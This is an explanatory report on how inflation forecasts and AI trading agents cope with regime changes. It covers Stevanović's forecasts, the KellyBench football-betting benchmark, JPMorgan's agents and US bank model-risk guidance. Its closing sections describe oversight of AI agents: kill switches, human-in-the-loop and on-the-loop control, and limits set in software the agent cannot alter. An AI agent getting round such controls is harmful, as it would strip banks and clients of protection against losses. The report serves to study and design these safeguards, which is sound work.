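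Trading returns are so noisy that a change in a strategy's performance can take years to detect. Suppose competitors copy a strategy and its true Sharpe ratio falls from 1 to 0 as a result. Detecting the fall with 80% power takes about eight years, as long as it takes to show that a strategy with a ratio of 1 has any skill. A trader who relies on returns to detect such changes will therefore usually notice them far too late.

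### The inflation of 2021

Rolling windows and alarms need some data from the new regime, so a forecaster who wants to predict a change before it happens needs another source of information. Stevanović tested whether the 1970s could be that source, using data up to December 2020 to forecast each month of 2021, when annualized monthly US inflation averaged 6.93%. The last column of the table shows the average gap between the monthly forecasts and the actual figures, calculated from Stevanović's results.

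| Method | Average forecast for 2021 | Average monthly error, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Simple equation, data from 1960 to 2020 | 3.52% | 3.5 |
| Equation that switches between two regimes | 3.29% | 3.8 |
| Equation whose parameters drift over time | 1.73% | 5.3 |
| Average of five machine-learning models | 3.00% | 4.2 |
| Simple equation plus its errors from 1978 | 6.83% | 2.8 |
| Simple equation, data from 1973 to 1980 only | 6.19% | 2.1 |
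| Simple equation, weighted by oil prices | 7.82% | 1.9 |

Economists would expect the second, third and fourth methods to adapt, but all three did worse than the simple equation. In December 2020 the latest data still came from the old regime, so the methods had no break to detect. The equation with drifting parameters did worst because it had adjusted in the wrong direction, to the falling prices of 2020. Even when Stevanović updated it every month during 2021, its next-month forecasts averaged only 4.88%.

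The last three methods draw on earlier periods. The first, an intercept correction, adds the equation's errors from an earlier episode to the new forecast. The equation's forecast was 3.1 points too low in the fifth month of the 1978 episode, so Stevanović raised the forecast for May 2021 from 3.51% to 6.61%. The oil-price method gives more weight to past months whose oil-price growth was closer to that of December 2020. A month whose yearly growth rate differed by 23 points counts about 60% as much as a perfect match, and one that differed by 70 points counts about 1% as much.

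The intercept correction's average forecast came within 0.1 points of the year's actual average, partly because its errors cancelled out. It forecast 8.28% for August, when the actual figure was 3.41%, and 4.65% for October, when the actual figure was 11.51%. Month by month, it was only about a fifth more accurate than the uncorrected equation. A forecaster could use the method to predict that a year will be bad, but not which months will be.

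A forecaster also has to pick the right episode. Of the 56 periods that Stevanović tried, 34 gave averages between 5.5% and 8.5%, so the result does not depend on one lucky choice. Stevanović also reports having used the 1970s to make a high forecast in May 2021, after prices had begun to rise quickly but long before most forecasters changed their minds. A check on the surge of 1979 came within half a point of the outcome. But inflation surged in both cases. The method's drawback is that it can forecast high inflation in years when oil prices recover and inflation stays low, and a test would have to include those years to measure this error.

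Stevanović tested whether language models could draw on the 1970s in the same way. Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4o forecast 2021 inflation from the data available at different dates. In some runs, the prompt described an economist who had worked through the oil shocks, and in others it described one whose career began in the mid-2000s. The table gives the average forecasts for the whole year.

| Latest data in the prompt | Experienced economist | Young economist | Gap | Gap per month still to forecast |
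|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | 3.87% | 2.42% | 1.45 | 1.5 |
| March 2021 | 5.33% | 3.63% | 1.70 | 2.3 |
| September 2021 | 6.08% | 5.70% | 0.38 | 1.5 |

By the autumn, nine of the year's twelve figures were in the data and therefore the same for both roles, so the yearly averages had to converge. For the remaining months, the two roles were as far apart as in January. Stevanović reads the shrinking gap as learning, because a young economist should revise more after a surprise, but the last column suggests that the shared figures explain it.

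Memory of 2021 may have affected one role's forecasts more than the other's, although a January forecast of 3.87% is too low to be simple recall of the outcome. The experiment does show that a paragraph of invented biography can change a forecast by about 1.5 percentage points, and that nine months of surprising data did not remove the effect.

### New information in the prompt

A language model can adapt in ways that an equation cannot. The fastest way is for the user or a search tool to add new information to the prompt, which changes how probable each possible next word is. This takes seconds and costs almost nothing.

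Evidence on how well models adapt to new information is mixed. GPT-5's nowcasts of US inflation rose sharply within a day in April 2026, while search results did not clearly improve GPT-4 Turbo's forecasts. Stevanović's experiment suggests that models can respond in the right direction but too weakly. With data up to March 2021, the forecast made in the role of a young economist implies inflation of about 3.4% for the rest of the year, and the one made in the role of an experienced economist implies about 5.6%. The actual average was about 7.8%. Both forecasts were well above those from January, but the models' training and assigned roles still kept them too low.

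A prompt also helps only if it contains the right information. A model given last month's prices but no news about a bank run cannot respond to the run, and a user who has not noticed the run may not think to supply the news.

### Retraining on new text

A developer can instead train the model further on recent text, or train a new one. This stores the new knowledge in the model's parameters, so it no longer has to fit in a prompt. But training is slow. GPT-5, for example, came out in 2025 with knowledge that ended in 2024. The developer, not the bank or investor using the model, also decides when to retrain. Retraining therefore cannot help with the first step, noticing the change.

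It may also help less than expected with the second step, because old data can outweigh new data. If a forecaster has 60 years of inflation averaging 3.5% and adds one year at 7%, the average rises to only 3.56%. A language model does not simply average its training text, and people write far more about a surprising year than a dull one, so its forecasts might change much more than that average. They might change too much if a model trained on thousands of articles about the last inflation surge predicts another one.

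The yearly versions of ChronoGPT would allow a direct test, though only on a very small model. Researchers could ask the 2020 and 2022 versions to forecast inflation in 2023 and 2024, giving both the same recent data in the prompt. Any difference would come from the extra text and training, since neither version was trained on the outcomes.

### Memory and reflection

Some trading agents keep notes. After each decision, the software saves what the agent saw, what it did and how the trade turned out. Before the next decision, it searches the notes for the most relevant ones and adds them to the prompt. In a technique called reflection, the model also writes a short lesson from its results, such as "I sold too early after good earnings", and the software saves that too.

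Xia and colleagues describe how an agent may keep recent events in a working memory, older notes in a store searched by similarity of meaning, and facts in a structured database. They expect memory and reflection to help agents adjust to new regimes, but add that such agents need firm risk limits in case they drift into dangerous behaviour.

Most notes come from ordinary times. Suppose that an agent has 500 notes from calm markets and five from a crash, and retrieves ten for each decision. If the search ignores market conditions, the chance that at least one of the ten comes from the crash is about 10%. If it looks for notes from days with similar price swings, it may find all five. The search rule therefore plays the same role as the oil-price weights in Stevanović's equation. It can only find episodes that the agent has been through or that someone has written into its notes.

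FinMem, a trading system with a layered memory, trailed buy-and-hold in both rising and falling markets in FINSABER's tests. This is evidence against the system as a whole, but it does not show whether the memory helped. Measuring the memory's effect would require running the system with and without it over a period that includes a change in market regime.

### Revising a strategy over a football season

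The most ambitious route is for an agent to change its own strategy when the results are poor. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested this with football betting. The team works at General Reasoning, a company that builds environments for training and testing agents. Each agent bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season, simulated as 120 match days. It started with the equivalent of £100,000 and had results going back to 1993, player statistics and bookmakers' odds. It could write and run its own forecasting programs. It had to place at least one bet, of as little as a penny, on every match day, and it received the results before the next match day.

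For a bet that pays a profit of *b* pounds for each pound staked, with a probability *p* of winning, the Kelly criterion gives a stake, as a share of one's money, of

f = p − (1 − p)/b

With *b* = 1, this is the 2*p* − 1 rule for a bet that doubles the stake or loses it. Suppose a bet on an away win pays a profit of £2 for each pound staked, and the bettor thinks it has a 40% chance. Then *f* is 0.40 − 0.60/2 = 0.10, so the bettor stakes 10% of their bankroll. At a chance of one in three, *f* is zero, and at lower chances it is negative, so in either case the bettor doesn't bet.

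The formula assumes that the bettor has the right probability. After conditions change, the bettor's estimate is likely to be wrong, and many professional bettors stake only a fraction of what the formula suggests. The table shows the typical growth in a bettor's money per bet, calculated from the average logarithm of wealth, for a bettor who believes the chance is 40%.

| True chance of winning | Full Kelly stake (10%) | Quarter Kelly stake (2.5%) |
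|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.98% | +0.43% |
| 33.3% | −0.94% | −0.06% |
| 30% | −1.89% | −0.31% |

The smaller stake gives up more than half of the growth when the estimate is right, but it reduces the loss about 15-fold when the true chance is one in three. Staking less therefore limits the damage from a change even before anyone has noticed it.

Grady and colleagues ran five models five times each, all on the same season.

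| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Only three of the 25 runs made money, and six lost everything. The bookmakers' margin of about 5.3% explains some of this, because a bettor with no better information than the bookmaker loses about 5% of each stake on average. But all five models also used worse probabilities than those implied by the odds. Careful staking could slow the losses but not make such forecasts profitable.

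The season differed from the past in ways the agents could have noticed. Only 82 of the 380 matches (22%) were draws, compared with a historical average of 97 (26%). In one run, GLM-5 assumed a constant draw rate of 25%. In each of three reports on its own performance, it correctly attributed its losses to that assumption and to an exaggerated home advantage, but it fixed neither. A reflection system would store notes like these, so having a correct diagnosis in memory does not guarantee a better strategy.

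Three clubs were new to the division that year. One of them, Luton Town, had last played at the top level in 1992, so the league data contained no Luton matches. In 22 of the 25 runs, the agent had no general method for such teams. In one GLM-5 run, the agent recognised that its apparent advantage on Luton was an error and stopped betting on Luton's matches, but it kept betting on the other two promoted clubs. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes judged its program's forecast for a promoted club implausible, then followed the program anyway. This may be partly because the instructions told agents to follow a rules-based strategy and not their intuition.

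A few agents did respond to their losses. One Claude run cut its stakes from 25% to 15% of the Kelly amount, and another switched to a method that relied more on the bookmakers' odds. One GPT-5.4 run concluded that it could not beat the market and bet pennies for the rest of the season.

Runs that kept updating their strategy lost 11.1% on average, compared with 49.6% for those that partly updated it and 70.0% for those that never did. Grady and colleagues present this as evidence that adapting improves results. But the adaptive runs they describe came from GPT-5.4 and Claude, the two strongest models, which also forecast better and staked more carefully. Claude's average loss over all its runs was close to 11.1%. To separate the effect of adaptation from differences between models, researchers would have to compare runs of the same model with and without permission to update. Grady and colleagues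 are also inconsistent about how common the failure to adapt was. They write that most runs never updated their forecasting program, but their table of failures counts seven of 25.

Access to more than 30 research papers did not improve Claude's results, but its average loss over three runs shrank to 0.7% when Grady and colleagues gave it the checklist that betting professionals had written to grade strategies. The checklist includes questions such as whether the agent treats promoted teams separately and whether it stakes a fraction of the Kelly amount. Claude could apply much of this advice but had not come up with it on its own.

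Two people also tried the task, and each had a week to build a forecasting program. One, who had two years of experience in football forecasting, made 5.1% on 39 bets. The other, an AI researcher new to betting, lost 4.3%. Both did better than any model's average, but the first bettor's strategy had a 38% chance of losing money by that bettor's own probabilities. One season is too short to tell whether a careful person would do better than a careful model.

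The season ended before the models' knowledge cutoffs, so the test is pseudo out-of-sample. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote that it knew Burnley had lost 3–0 to Manchester City but would rely on its program instead. Memory could only have helped the models, which makes their losses more convincing. The models date from early 2026. A run with a model of GPT-5.4's level costs about $2,000, which limits how often anyone can repeat the test.

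Football odds also respond less to bettors than share prices do to traders. When an agent revises its strategy in a real market, thousands of others may have made the same revision.

### Detecting the regime

A designer can make the market regime an explicit part of the system instead of waiting for an agent to notice a change. One component estimates which regime the market is in, and another chooses the holdings for that regime. The first component can be a statistical formula or a language model that reads news and economic data.

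In a small example of the statistical version, monthly inflation readings vary by about one point around 2% in a low regime and around 6% in a high one, and the system initially gives the high regime a 1% chance. A reading of 5% is about 55 times as likely in the high regime as in the low one, so the odds of the high regime rise from 1:99 to about 55:99, or a probability of 36%. After a second reading of 5%, the probability is 97%.

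Detection can therefore be fast if the designer has described the new regime correctly in advance, but real conditions may not match any regime the designer described. Stevanović's switching equation kept forecasting about 3% to 4% through September 2021, although the monthly figure had passed 10% in June.

JPMorgan strategists built eight AI agents that move money in response to changing market conditions, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan AI Agents Beat Traditional Investment Portfolios in Historical Simulations* (2026), which draws on a Bloomberg report. In backtests, all eight beat both a portfolio of 60% shares and 40% bonds and the bank's own rules-based regime model. The strategists, led by Thomas Salopek, warned that this does not prove AI can beat markets consistently, and wrote that they were "wary to hand off asset allocation decision-making to an agent".

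The rules-based model is a better comparison than the 60/40 portfolio because it is also designed to respond to changes in market conditions. But the comparison is fair only if the agents could not recall the test period. If the simulation covered 2022, when US shares and bonds fell together, an agent that recalled that year could have avoided the 60/40 portfolio's worst loss. PYMNTS does not name the test period or the underlying models, so readers cannot tell how much the agents might have memorised.

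Eight wins out of eight is also weaker evidence than it seems if the agents made similar trades, because they would then win and lose together. A more informative test would record each agent's regime label and the rules-based model's every week from now on. The bank could then measure how many days each took to recognise a change and how often each announced one that had not happened. Those figures would measure adaptation more directly than total return does, and they would accumulate sooner.

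### Monitoring and human override

Banks already have procedures for models that stop working. In the United States, the main guidance was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued in April 2011. These two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it on 17 April 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026).

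The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* describes two activities that can help a bank notice a change. In ongoing monitoring, the bank checks whether a model still performs as expected when its products, clients, data or market conditions change. In outcomes analysis, it compares the model's output with what happened. If the errors exceed the bank's own thresholds, it may adjust, re-estimate or rebuild the model. It may also apply an overlay, which corrects the output without changing the model. Stevanović's intercept correction is a kind of overlay.

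Suppose a lender's model predicts that 10% of a group of 1,000 borrowers will default. The expected number of defaults is 100, with a standard deviation of about 9.5 if defaults are independent, so 130 defaults would be a clear warning. But if the cause is concept shift, the warning comes only after the borrowers have stopped paying.

The 2026 guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, and so the systems this report is mainly about, because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It covers statistical models and other AI. Banks are supposed to set controls for the excluded tools through their own risk management. The guidance is also not binding, and supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring it. Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy, notes that the 2011 guidance was addressed to supervised banks of any size, whereas the agencies expect the new guidance to be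 most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) said that the agencies planned to request information about banks' use of AI. Examiners had already started asking banks about AI by June. Tolomia (2026), in *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus*, reported that routine examinations now cover how banks govern AI, risks from outside suppliers, and kill switches, which stop a system immediately.

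Later in the year, the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI, which it calls "Super Intelligence" in line with an October executive order. Its sixteen components include testing, performance monitoring and two forms of human control. A human in the loop approves an action before it happens, while a human on the loop watches the system and can step in. The framework suggests stronger controls where a failure would do more harm, regardless of how sophisticated the system is. A simple agent that can start payments could be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The framework guides examiners' judgement and does not set a level of losses or errors at which a bank must stop an agent.

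Trading agents are harder to monitor than credit models. A large bank may see thousands of loan outcomes a year, but it needs years of returns to tell that an agent has lost its skill. The supplier may also replace the underlying model, leaving the bank with a track record from a system it no longer uses. Banks can watch for earlier signs of change in the size of the agent's positions, the number of its trades and the accuracy of its forecasts.

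Human override has limits. A person who approves each trade can stop an obviously reckless order, but they have little time to think if the agent acts every few minutes. People can also miss the same change as the model. In the main US survey of professional forecasters, the average forecast for 2021 inflation across that year's four quarterly rounds was 3.89%, while the simple equation predicted 3.52%. Actual inflation was 6.93%, so overriding the equation with the forecasters' judgement would have gained little. A cap on borrowing or on the size of a single bet does not depend on anyone noticing that conditions have changed, but it has to be set beforehand, in software that the agent cannot alter.
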